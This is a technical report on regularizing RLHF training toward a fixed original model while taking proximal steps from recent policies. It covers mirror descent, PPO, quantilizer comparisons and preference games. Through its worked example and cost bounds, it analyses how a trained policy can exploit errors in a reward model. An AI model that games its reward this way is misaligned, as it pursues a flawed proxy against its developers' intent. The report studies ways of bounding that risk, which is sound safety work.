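# Regularizing toward a fixed original model while taking small steps from a recent policy

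## Two restraints on training and why they are separated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by rewarding the responses that people prefer. Developers usually restrain this training in two ways at once. One restraint keeps each update close to the latest version of the model, because large jumps can wreck training. The other keeps the finished model close to the original model, from which reward training began, because the reward is an imperfect measure and optimizing for it too heavily produces a model that exploits its errors. The two restraints are easy to confuse because both often penalize the same mathematical quantity. Some designs give each its own term and weight. Whether such a design keeps the guarantees of a penalty toward the original model alone depends on what those guarantees are.

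### Policy, reward model and original model

A language model is a *policy*, π, that assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y to a prompt. The formulas omit the prompt and hold for each prompt separately. The policy after t updates is π_t. The *original model*, μ, is the policy before reward training. Papers also call it the reference or, in work on games, the magnet.

The usual sequence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors, called labelers, supplied demonstrations and comparisons. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations to produce μ. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the *reward model*, on those rankings. It outputs one number r(y) per response, and the difference between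 two responses' numbers represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. Finally, the team trained the policy to score well on r. The reward was far from exact. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

To say how far a policy has moved from μ, most RLHF work uses the *KL divergence*:

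KL(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / μ(y) ).

The KL divergence of π from μ is the average of log(π/μ) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. As Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is not a true distance, since swapping π and μ changes its value. In this order, the penalty is large when π puts substantial probability on responses that are unlikely under μ.

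### The fixed-anchor objective

The standard objective rewards the policy and charges it for distance from μ:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖μ).

The coefficient τ sets the price of drift (papers also write it α, β or λ), and μ never changes during training.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best policy is degenerate and puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives errors in the reward model as the main motive for the penalty, because a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit them. The penalty does not correct those errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort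 hedge" that limits the damage from a faulty reward by limiting how far the policy may move.

The objective has an exact solution, and Lambert's derivation of it is short. Let Z be the sum over all responses of μ(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), and define

π*(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Substituting this into J and collecting terms gives

J(π) = τ log Z − τ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy. It is the original model with each response's probability scaled up exponentially in its reward. By the same identity, any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly τ · KL(π‖π*). Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that this also holds for sequences of decisions whose outcomes are partly random.

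Suppose μ gives an ordinary answer 99 percent of the time, with reward 0, and an unusual answer 1 percent of the time, with reward 1. The optimal policy gives the unusual answer 2.7 percent of the time at τ = 1, about 36 percent at τ = 0.25, and above 99 percent at τ = 0.1. More generally, *SAGE* (2026) proves that if only responses with total probability p under μ earn any reward, and none earns more than R, then the optimal policy shifts at most (e^(R/τ) − 1)·p of its probability away from μ.

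Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target distribution from getting the model to match it, and a training run can fail at either. The coefficient τ and the model μ determine the target, but not how large a step to take toward it.

### Mirror descent and the size of a step

Mirror descent is a general optimization method that answers this second question. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, describe each iteration as a trade between two terms: a linear approximation of the objective around the current point, and a *proximal term* that charges for distance from that point. With a fixed reward and KL divergence as the measure of distance, the update is

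π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes E_π[r(y)] − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t).

The recent policy π_t is the proximal center, and η is the step size; a larger η allows a bigger move. This is the fixed-anchor objective with μ replaced by π_t and τ replaced by 1/η, so its solution has the same form, with π_{t+1} proportional to π_t · exp(ηr).

The proximal term cannot prevent repeated updates from collapsing the policy onto the top response. Starting from μ, the policy after t updates is proportional to μ · exp(tηr), which is the fixed-anchor solution for τ = 1/(tη). In the example above, with η = 0.1, the unusual answer reaches 2.7 percent after 10 updates, 36 percent after 40 and over 99 percent after 100. A smaller step size only delays the collapse, and preventing it would require stopping early.

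A two-term update includes both penalties:

π_{t+1} = the policy that maximizes E_π[r(y)] − τ · KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t).

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) studies an update of this form under the name magnetic mirror descent. If the policy has already reached π*, any move would lower J and also incur a proximal penalty, so the policy stays. Now suppose the policy is somewhere else and still gives every response some probability. The proximal penalty is flat at its center, so a small enough move adds almost no penalty, while some direction still increases J. The policy therefore moves. This makes π* the only resting point, and its location depends on τ and μ but not on the step size η, which affects how fast the policy moves. Proving that the policy actually reaches π* takes a separate argument. The result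 also requires μ to stay fixed. If a developer replaces μ with a recent policy, the fixed term becomes a slow proximal term and the drift resumes.

The same flatness causes a practical difficulty. Tomar and colleagues note that if training takes only one gradient step on each batch, the proximal term has no effect, because its gradient at π_t is zero. It takes effect only from the second step.

### PPO with a KL penalty

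Most early RLHF systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO samples actions from the current policy, then takes several passes of gradient steps over the same data. It *clips* the ratio of each sampled action's new probability to its old one, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. Once an update has made a good action 20 percent more likely, or a bad action 20 percent less likely, moving the probability further in that direction no longer improves the objective.

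Schulman and colleagues found that training needed some restraint of this kind. On seven robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training with no restraint averaged −0.39, while clipping reached 0.82 and a KL penalty measured from the previous policy reached 0.74 at best. That penalty is closely related to mirror descent. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a mirror descent step is equivalent to maximizing PPO's objective with a KL penalty, provided the new policy comes first in the divergence, whereas Schulman and colleagues had put the old policy first.

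The simulated robots learned from scratch, so there was no original model worth preserving. Cha and Cho (2025) observe in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that classical PPO measures change from the previous policy, while alignment work almost always anchors to the initial supervised model. RLHF adds this second restraint to PPO without removing the first. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) say in *OR Else* that the frozen reference and the policy that generates the current batch "serve different purposes". InstructGPT kept the clipping inside the optimizer and put the penalty toward μ in the reward. The reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, but every token (a word or piece of a word) has a penalty subtracted from its reward, equal to τ times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under μ. These penalties add up to τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))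 over the response, and the average of that sum over responses drawn from π is τ · KL(π‖μ), the penalty in J.

Real training runs only approximate the mathematics above. PPO-style algorithms optimize substitute objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges, so π* is their target but not necessarily their result. Clipping is also a looser restraint than a proximal penalty. Tomar and colleagues explain that the gradient averages over a whole batch, so an update can push a token's ratio outside the clipping range even after that token has stopped contributing. Rane and colleagues add that clipping sets no hard bound on KL divergence or cumulative drift.

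*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) argues that the two restraints conflict. On its account, the policy must stay near both μ and π_t, so as π_t moves away from μ, the overlap between the two neighborhoods shrinks and excludes good policies. This seems half right. A limit on one update puts no policy permanently out of reach, since the next update starts where the last one ended. The penalty toward μ does make distant policies permanently less attractive, but that is its purpose, and a developer who finds it too strict can lower τ.

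Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In the PPO literature, "trust region" means the neighborhood of the last policy, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it for the penalty toward the original model. Similarly, β denotes the weight of the proximal penalty in Schulman and colleagues' paper but the weight of the fixed penalty in the InstructGPT paper.

### Preference games

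Using a reward model assumes that one number per response can summarize what people prefer. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent those preferences. A *preference game* uses the comparisons directly. Two policies each answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response. Sokota and colleagues define a *Nash equilibrium* as a pair of policies in which each is optimal as long as the other does not change. If τ times each player's KL divergence from μ is subtracted from its payoff, the solution is a *regularized Nash equilibrium*. Against a fixed opponent, each player then has the ordinary fixed-anchor objective, with the win rate against that opponent as the reward, so the equilibrium policy is proportional to μ · exp(win rate/τ). But the win rate changes when the opponent does, and in training the opponent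 is usually a copy of the same model.

### Three senses of the guarantee

If every reward lies between 0 and R, the fixed-anchor solution has three properties that a design with a separate proximal term might preserve.

It might reach the same final policy, meaning that the latest policy itself, and not just the average of all past policies, approaches π* (or, in a game, the regularized equilibrium). The shortfall formula is the natural measure of how close the latest policy is.

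The same limit on divergence from the original model can hold even if training stops well short of π*. The penalty is zero for the original model μ, so J(μ) is at least 0. Any policy that scores at least as well as μ on the fixed-anchor objective must therefore have KL(π‖μ) no greater than R/τ.

The remaining property is a limit on how much more common a rare harmful response can become. Because Z is at least 1, π*(y) is never more than e^(R/τ) times μ(y) for any response y, however wrong its reward. With R/τ = 5, a harmful response that the original model gives once in a million times can become at most 148 times as common. Liu, crediting earlier work by Foster and colleagues, states this cap for text generation, where each token simply extends the response. When the outcomes of actions are partly random, this argument fails, and Liu proves a weaker power-law relation instead. Jessica Taylor's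 proposed "quantilizers" have a similar cap. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of some trusted distribution of actions, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Taylor proposed them because a utility function may leave out things its operators care about, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

A limit on divergence does not supply this cap. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) includes a general lemma that if KL(π‖μ) is at most δ, then π(y) is at most μ(y) · exp(1 + δ/μ(y)). For a one-in-a-million response, the exponent is in the millions, so the bound is far above 1 and rules nothing out. A tighter bound would not supply the cap either, because a policy could raise that response's probability to 40 percent with a divergence of about 4.9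 nats, which is within the limit of 5.

Coming close to the right final policy, π*, does not guarantee the cap either. Suppose π* gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times, and a trained policy gives it once in 100 but otherwise keeps the same proportions. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.04 nats, so the trained policy scores as nearly optimal on the fixed-anchor objective even though it produces the harmful response a hundred times as often. The cap is guaranteed only if training reaches π* exactly, so an approximate result needs a separate check on probability ratios.

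The cap applies to good responses as much as to bad ones. According to Cha and Cho, if the original model almost never produces a desirable behavior, training seldom samples it, and when it does, the penalty can outweigh the reward.

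## Proofs for a fixed reward

If the reward never changes and every update solves its maximization problem exactly, the two-term update converges to the fixed-anchor optimum π*, and a short formula gives the policy at every step. This is the best case, because neural networks only approximate such updates. Derivations below without a named source are original.

### One step in closed form

The two-term update maximizes expected reward minus τ · KL(π‖μ) and (1/η) · KL(π‖π_t). Multiplying by η and writing out both divergences turns this into the average, over responses drawn from π, of

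ηr(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + log π_t(y) − (1 + ητ) · log π(y).

The first three terms are the logarithm of π_t · μ^(ητ) · exp(ηr). Dividing everything by 1 + ητ therefore leaves a constant minus the KL divergence of π from one particular distribution, and the maximum lies where that divergence is zero:

π_{t+1} ∝ [π_t · μ^(ητ) · exp(ηr)]^(1/(1+ητ)).

The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1". Sokota and colleagues give this formula for magnetic mirror descent. Without the reward, the new policy would be a *geometric mixture* of π_t and μ, which is a product of powers of the two. The reward shifts that mixture toward high-scoring responses.

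Sokota and colleagues also prove that the step is identical to an ordinary mirror descent step with a smaller step size, η/(1+ητ), on an adjusted reward:

r(y) − τ · log(π_t(y)/μ(y)).

InstructGPT subtracted the same log ratio from its reward, so a PPO system with the penalty inside the reward approximates the same kind of step. The two-term update has an effective step size of η/(1+ητ), which is below 1/τ for any η, so it cannot overshoot π* when the reward is fixed. A developer who puts the penalty in the reward can choose any step size, and one above 1/τ carries the policy past π*. Above 2/τ, each overshoot is larger than the last and training diverges.

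### The path from the original model

Training starts at μ. Suppose that after t updates the policy has the form π_t ∝ μ · exp(w_t r) for some number w_t, which is true at the start with w_0 = 0. Substituting this into the closed form, the powers of μ combine to exactly 1, and the next policy has the same form with

w_{t+1} = (w_t + η)/(1 + ητ).

The gap between w_t and 1/τ shrinks by the factor 1/(1+ητ) at every update, so

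w_t = (1/τ) · (1 − (1+ητ)^(−t)).

The fixed-anchor optimum is μ · exp(r/τ), normalized. Each policy on the path has the same form with w_t in place of 1/τ, so it is the exact optimum for a fixed-anchor objective with a stronger penalty, whose coefficient is 1/w_t. After one update that coefficient is τ + 1/η, because π_0 = μ makes both penalties relative to μ. The coefficient then falls toward τ, and the policy approaches π*.

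With the proximal term alone, w_t = ηt, which grows without limit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this formula for exact mirror descent in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. The two updates follow the same curve of policies, μ · exp(wr), and differ only in how far along it they go. Unlike the two-term update, the proximal-only run has to be stopped at the right time to end at π*, when ηt reaches 1/τ. That would require knowing the effective step size, which clipping and noisy gradients obscure.

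Each policy μ · exp(wr) on this curve maximizes expected reward minus KL(π‖μ)/w, so no policy with an equal or smaller divergence from μ has a higher expected reward. A proximal term can change which point on the curve training has reached after a given number of updates, but it cannot improve the best available tradeoff between reward and divergence.

The policy converges exponentially, at a rate that depends on the product ητ. Closing 99 percent of the gap in w_t takes log(100)/log(1+ητ) updates, which is 21 at ητ = 0.25 and about 920 at ητ = 0.005. A weak anchor with small steps therefore takes a long time to have its full effect. The general theorem of Sokota and colleagues guarantees that KL(π*‖π_t) shrinks at least as fast as (1+ητ)^(−t) if η is at most τ/L², where L measures how quickly the reward changes as the policy changes. A fixed reward has L = 0, so the guarantee holds for every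 step size.

The explicit path also bounds the relative error in each response's probability, which a small KL divergence does not. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then π_t(y)/π*(y) is within a factor of exp((R/τ)(1+ητ)^(−t)) of 1 for every response y, so rare responses converge along with common ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an ordinary one, a good one, and one that exploits an error in the reward model. The original model produces them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Let τ = 0.25 and η = 1.

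Multiplying the original model's three probabilities by 1, e² and e⁴ and rescaling gives the fixed-anchor optimum of 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. Its divergence from the original model is 0.92 nats. The table compares the two-term update with the proximal term alone.

| Updates | Exploit probability, two-term | KL from μ, two-term | Exploit probability, proximal only | KL from μ, proximal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
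| 1 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 4.22 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.89 | above 0.999 | 4.60 |
| Limit | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1 | 4.61 |

The first updates are almost the same in both designs, so a short run would hardly distinguish them. The proximal-only run reaches the fixed-anchor optimum exactly at its fourth update. By the tenth, it scores −0.09 on the fixed-anchor objective, below the untrained model's 0.055. The two-term run scores 0.183 at that point, close to the maximum of 0.187.

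Even with the anchor, the exploit still becomes 26 times as common as before, because the reward model scores it highest and the coefficient allows that much movement. But the anchor gives training a stopping point that a developer can calculate in advance from μ, τ and the reward.

Whether a stopping place is desirable depends on the reward. Huang and colleagues treat the proximal-only limit as the goal, which is right when the reward is correct, as with a reliable check of mathematical answers. They prove that the expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most log(1/p)/(ηt), where p is the probability that the original model gives a highest-reward response. In the example, the highest-reward response is the exploit, so the theorem guarantees that the model will learn it.

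### Bounds on divergence, probability and cost

Besides the limit of R/τ on divergence from the original model, the curve of policies gives a second bound, which is tighter when the anchor is strong. As w increases, KL(π_w‖μ) grows at the rate w times the variance of the reward under π_w. A quantity confined to an interval of length R has a variance of at most R²/4. Adding up the growth from 0 to 1/τ gives

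KL(π*‖μ) ≤ R²/(8τ²).

Huang and colleagues use Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, to prove a more general form. The new bound is smaller than R/τ whenever R/τ is below 8. In the example, the new bound is 2 nats, R/τ is 4, and the true value is 0.92. The divergence only increases along the curve, so both bounds also hold for every policy on the two-term path.

The *ratio bound* limits individual responses. On the path, π_t(y)/μ(y) equals exp(w_t r(y))/Z_t, where Z_t is the average of exp(w_t r) under μ and so lies between 1 and exp(w_t R). Hence

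exp(−R/τ) ≤ π_t(y)/μ(y) ≤ exp(R/τ).

The upper limit is the cap on rare harmful responses. The lower limit protects behavior the original model already has. If that model refuses a request with some probability, training cannot reduce that probability by more than the same factor. In the example, the ordinary response must keep at least 1.8 percent of its original probability, and it keeps 47 percent.

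Both limits depend only on the difference between the highest and lowest reward, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. A learned reward model often has no fixed range, so its output has to be clipped or rescaled to set R. Otherwise one extreme score can make the bound useless.

The cost bound follows directly. Let c(y) be any non-negative cost, such as harm to a user, that the reward model ignores. The expected cost under the trained policy is the sum over responses of μ(y) · c(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)), so

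E_π[c] ≤ exp(R/τ) · E_μ[c].

If the original model is safe on average, the trained model is at most exp(R/τ) times less safe. This holds even if c is unknown and related to the reward in the worst possible way.

Quantilizers have a guarantee of the same type. They cap probability ratios at 1/q, so expected cost can rise by at most the same factor, which MIRI gives as 10 for the best tenth of actions and 100 for the best hundredth. The Alignment Forum post *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes an unknown non-negative cost whose average under the reference distribution is at most 1. Setting 1/q equal to exp(R/τ) translates one guarantee into the other.

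| τ, with R = 1 | Better of the two KL bounds (nats) | Cap on probability ratio and cost | q with the same cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.43 | 0.66 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 55 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.000045 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^−15 |

In the example, the fixed-anchor optimum makes the exploit 25.9 times as common as it is in the original model. A quantilizer with that cap would give the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.741 and 0.259. Its exploit rate is the same, but its expected reward is 0.63 instead of 0.42, because it never gives the ordinary response. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates a theorem of Jessica Taylor's that, against hidden costs, no strategy with the same cap has a better worst-case guarantee. However, the quantilizer moves further from the original model on average,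 with a KL divergence of 2.4 nats, and eliminates some of the original model's behavior altogether. A KL penalty is not the most efficient way to cap harm, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who also wants to preserve ordinary behavior.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the cost is non-negative. Carey proves that if the part of the designer's intent missing from the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, no strategy except exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. The average cost under μ could then be low because large benefits offset severe harms, and training might amplify only the harms. The fixed-anchor bound fails for the same reason.

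A cap is also weaker over several decisions than over one. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If some harm requires n unusual responses to n separately rewarded prompts, the KL penalty's caps multiply, so the combination can become exp(nR/τ) times as likely.

### How a small coefficient empties the bound

At τ = 0.03 and R = 1, the ratio bound allows a factor of about 3 × 10^14. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound restricts a response only if the original model gives it less than once in 300 trillion samples. Individual long responses are often that improbable, because their probability is a product over hundreds of tokens. But a developer cares about categories of response, such as all working instructions for a weapon, and the same factor applies to a category's total probability. Few categories worth worrying about are rare enough for the bound to restrict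 them.

In the worked example, lowering τ to 0.03 makes the optimal policy choose the exploit on all but about one in two million attempts. Training still converges to this optimum with the fixed anchor in place, so a proof of convergence doesn't show that the anchor keeps the policy from choosing the exploit. How strongly the anchor restrains the policy depends on R/τ.

A small coefficient does less damage when the original model already earns the full reward R with probability p. Z_t is then at least p · exp(w_t R), so no response can become more than 1/p times as common, whatever the coefficient. With a pass-or-fail reward and an original model that passes 20 percent of the time on some prompt, the factor is at most 5 for that prompt. As the penalty vanishes, the policy approaches the original model restricted to its passing responses, which is a quantilizer with q = p. This cap holds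 even for the proximal term alone, so it is not a reason to use a fixed anchor. This protection also disappears when an exploit scores higher than every legitimate response, because p is then the probability of the exploit.

### Rewards that change during training

Developers sometimes retrain the reward model partway through, and in a preference game the reward changes whenever the opponent does. The policy then no longer follows a single curve, but the ratio bound still holds. The proof is by induction and is again original.

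Let D_t be the difference between the largest and smallest values of log(π_t(y)/μ(y)) over all responses. At the start π_0 = μ, so D_0 = 0. Taking the logarithm of the closed form shows that each update adds η times the current reward to these log ratios, divides the result by 1 + ητ, and subtracts a constant. The constant does not affect differences, and the reward can add at most ηR to the spread, so

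D_{t+1} ≤ (D_t + ηR)/(1 + ητ).

If D_t is at most R/τ, the right-hand side is at most (R/τ + ηR)/(1 + ητ), which equals R/τ. The spread therefore never exceeds R/τ. Since π_t and μ both sum to 1, their log ratio cannot be positive for every response or negative for every response. This means zero lies between its smallest and largest values, so every log ratio is between −R/τ and R/τ.

The argument holds however the reward changes, even if an adversary chooses it at every step, as long as it stays between 0 and R. The step size can also vary, since η cancels. In a preference game with win rates between 0 and 1, the cap of exp(1/τ) holds throughout training, though the argument does not establish whether the policies converge.

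Applying the update t times gives π_t ∝ μ · exp(w_t · r̄_t), where r̄_t is a weighted average of all the rewards used so far. Each later update multiplies a reward's weight by 1/(1+ητ), so the average favors recent rewards. The two-term policy is therefore the fixed-anchor optimum for r̄_t. The divergence bounds and the cost bound still hold, because r̄_t also lies between 0 and R.

The effect of old rewards fades under the two-term update, which is a practical advantage over the proximal term alone. Suppose the developer in the worked example discovers the exploit after ten updates and changes its reward to 0. By then, the two-term update has multiplied the exploit's probability relative to the ordinary response by about 36. Ten updates later, that factor has fallen to 1.5. Under the proximal term alone, the factor is 22,000 when the developer changes the reward and stays there, because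 neither the new reward nor the proximal term pulls the policy back.

The induction requires μ to stay fixed, updates to be exact and training to begin at μ. The last condition is the easiest to relax. If training begins at another policy whose log ratios to μ have a finite spread, any excess of that spread over R/τ shrinks by the factor 1/(1+ητ) per update. Inexact updates are a bigger problem because each one can add an error to the log ratio that this argument does not bound.

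### Objectives that share one weight between two penalties

Papers on language models often write the two penalties with different symbols, and one common choice hides the strength of the final anchor. He and colleagues maximize

E_π[A(y)] − β · ( α · KL(π‖μ) + (1−α) · KL(π‖π_t) ).

A is the *advantage*, the reward minus the current policy's average reward. Subtracting that average does not change the update, so A can be replaced with r. β is the overall regularization strength, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how it is divided between the two targets. In the notation used so far, τ = αβ and 1/η = β(1−α).

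He and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to a single KL penalty of weight β toward the geometric mixture μ^α · π_t^(1−α). The underlying identity holds for any number of reference models. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL divergences from several distributions equals the divergence from their geometric mixture plus a constant that does not depend on π. The solution of one step is

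π_{t+1} ∝ μ^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(A/β).

It would be natural to conclude that β is the strength of the anchor. That is true of the first update only, when π_t is still μ. Afterwards the mixture moves with π_t, and training stops moving only when the new policy equals the old one. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t and cancelling the shared power leaves π^α ∝ μ^α · exp(r/β), or

π ∝ μ · exp(r/(αβ)).

The final policy is the fixed-anchor optimum with coefficient αβ. This report derives that result from the published formula. At step t, w_t = (1/(αβ)) · (1 − (1−α)^t).

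The worked example corresponds to β = 1.25 and α = 0.2, which give a final coefficient of βα = 0.25. Lowering α to 0.05 with β unchanged reduces the coefficient to 0.0625. The exploit's eventual probability then rises from 26 percent to 99.7 percent, and the cap on probability ratios rises from 55 to about 9 million. Training also approaches the final policy more slowly, with the gap shrinking by 5 percent per update instead of 20 percent. The policy could therefore still be close to the original model after a short training run, even though further training would move it much farther away.

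He and colleagues attribute the benefit of their objective to the mixture, which moves closer to the optimal distribution as training proceeds and so covers high-reward responses better. The mixture does move this way, but with exact updates and a fixed reward, training still ends at a distribution on the curve μ · exp(wr), which any fixed-anchor objective can reach with a suitable τ. The gain in reward at equal divergence that they report in experiments must therefore come from how well each method approximates its updates, not from a better target. A fair comparison would also set τ equal to αβ rather than β.

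Other versions avoid the ambiguity. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same method, gives each penalty its own coefficient. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies the reward by a step size η and gives the two penalties weights of αη and 1−αη. After dividing by η, the weight on μ is α whatever the step size, so a developer can change the speed of training without changing the policy it converges to. The table uses each paper's own symbols.

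| Objective | Final coefficient toward μ | Factor by which the gap shrinks per update |
|---|---|---|
| Sokota and colleagues, with α for τ | α | 1/(1+ηα) |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | αβ | 1−α |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | α | β/(α+β) |
| *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* | α | 1−αη |

Rescaling the reward can change the effective coefficient even when the objective states the coefficient explicitly. The algorithm in the 2025 paper divides the advantages by their standard deviation, σ, before each update. Dividing the reward by σ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the coefficient by σ, so the anchor has strength ασ in units of the original reward. If the policy starts to produce responses with similar scores, σ falls and the anchor weakens, even though α and μ stay the same.

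## Proofs for preference games

In a preference game, the reward for a response y is its win rate against the current policy, written P(y ≻ π_t), so each update changes the rewards. The two-term update still converges to the regularized Nash equilibrium, but only if the step size is small enough. The number of updates can grow as 1/τ². Derivations without a named source are original to this report.

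### The regularized equilibrium

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, charge each policy for its own divergence from the original model:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π‖μ) + τ · KL(π'‖μ).

They prove that exactly one policy, called π* in this section, scores at least 1/2 against every opponent on this measure. π* is proportional to μ · exp(win rate/τ), but the win rates are measured against π* itself, so it can't be found in a single calculation.

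The equilibrium cannot be far from μ. Setting μ as the opponent gives P(π* ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π*‖μ) ≥ 1/2, and since no win rate exceeds 1,

KL(π*‖μ) ≤ 1/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5 nats, half the general bound R/τ. The definition also implies that no policy with an equal or smaller divergence from μ beats π* more than half the time.

Munos and colleagues argue for the equilibrium with an example in which three groups of people each have a firm opinion about a different pair of three responses. If the groups are nearly equal in size, the unregularized equilibrium gives each response about a third of the time. A policy that maximizes a learned reward always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the size of one group can change which response it gives. However, a KL penalty toward μ would also remove this abrupt switch, so the example is partly an argument for regularization. Preferences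 can also be cyclic, which is the stronger reason to use a game.

### Why plain mirror descent circles

Munos and colleagues show that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

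Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case, in which the judge always picks the winner. If μ is uniform, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. If the policy plays rock slightly too often, paper has the highest win rate, so the update makes paper more common, which in turn favors scissors. Each update responds to the policy's past behavior, so the policy circles the equilibrium.

With the proximal term alone, each update multiplies the size of a small deviation by √(1 + η²/12). This factor is above 1 for every step size η, so a smaller step slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it. At η = 1, the deviation grows by 4 percent per update and is 2.4 times as large after one lap of about 22 updates. Adding the fixed anchor divides the factor by 1 + ητ. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the deviation shrinks by 5 percent per update and ends a lap at 29 percent of its starting size.

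Many older guarantees for games are about the average of all past policies, which can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps circling. Munos and colleagues point out that using this average for language models would mean storing and sampling from many past models.

### Magnetic mirror descent

In magnetic mirror descent, both players apply the two-term update at the same time, each against the other's current policy. In a preference game, two copies that start at μ stay identical, so a developer needs to train only one model. The convergence theorem of Sokota and colleagues allows any step size when the reward is fixed, but here it requires η to be at most τ/L²:

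KL(π*‖π_t) ≤ (1 + ητ)^(−t) · KL(π*‖μ).

L measures how sensitive the payoffs are to the players' policies. In a game with a table of payoffs, L is the largest absolute payoff, so L = 1 for win rates between 0 and 1. The theorem concerns the latest policy, and each update takes no more computation than ordinary mirror descent.

At τ = 0.1 and L = 1, the largest step size η the theorem allows is 0.1. The bound then falls by a factor of 1.01 per update, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 700 updates. Because the largest allowed step size is proportional to τ, ητ is τ²/L² at that step size, and the number of updates grows as 1/τ². The same reduction takes about 7,700 updates at τ = 0.03 and 69,000 at τ = 0.01.

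The reason for the limit on η is visible in an exact identity for one update of the preference game:

(1 + ητ) · KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) − ητ · KL(π_{t+1}‖π*) + ηS,

where S = Σ_y (π_{t+1}(y) − π*(y)) · (P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π*)).

S is the error from using win rates against π_t, which are out of date once the policy has moved. Without S, the theorem's rate would follow for any step size. If the update could use win rates against π_{t+1}, S would be zero, because one player's gain is the other's loss. S is therefore small when π_{t+1} is close to π_t. By *Pinsker's inequality*, the total absolute difference between two distributions is at most the square root of twice their KL divergence. This bounds S and implies that the two negative terms outweigh ηS whenever η is at most τ/L².

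Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate changes no update but lowers L from 1 to 1/2. A step size of up to 4τ is therefore safe in any preference game, which cuts the 700 updates to about 180.

Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, the number of updates needed does grow as 1/τ², as the theorem's bound does. The best constant step size there is 12τ, and each update then shrinks the divergence by a factor of 1 + 12τ². At τ = 0.01, a thousandfold reduction takes about 5,800 updates. The theorem overestimates this number by a factor of about 3, even with L = 1/2.

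The theorem covers less when a game involves several moves. Sokota and colleagues prove convergence for policies represented as plans for the whole game, with a measure of distance suited to that representation. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates each decision separately, and for this method they prove only that if the updates stop changing the policy, that policy is a regularized equilibrium. This limit applies to conversations with a language model, which involve several moves, though a single response can be treated as one move.

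### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent. Each update has three steps:

1. Form the geometric mixture m_t ∝ π_t^(1−ητ) · μ^(ητ).
2. Find the win rate P(y ≻ m_t) of each response against that mixture.
3. Set π_{t+1} ∝ m_t · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

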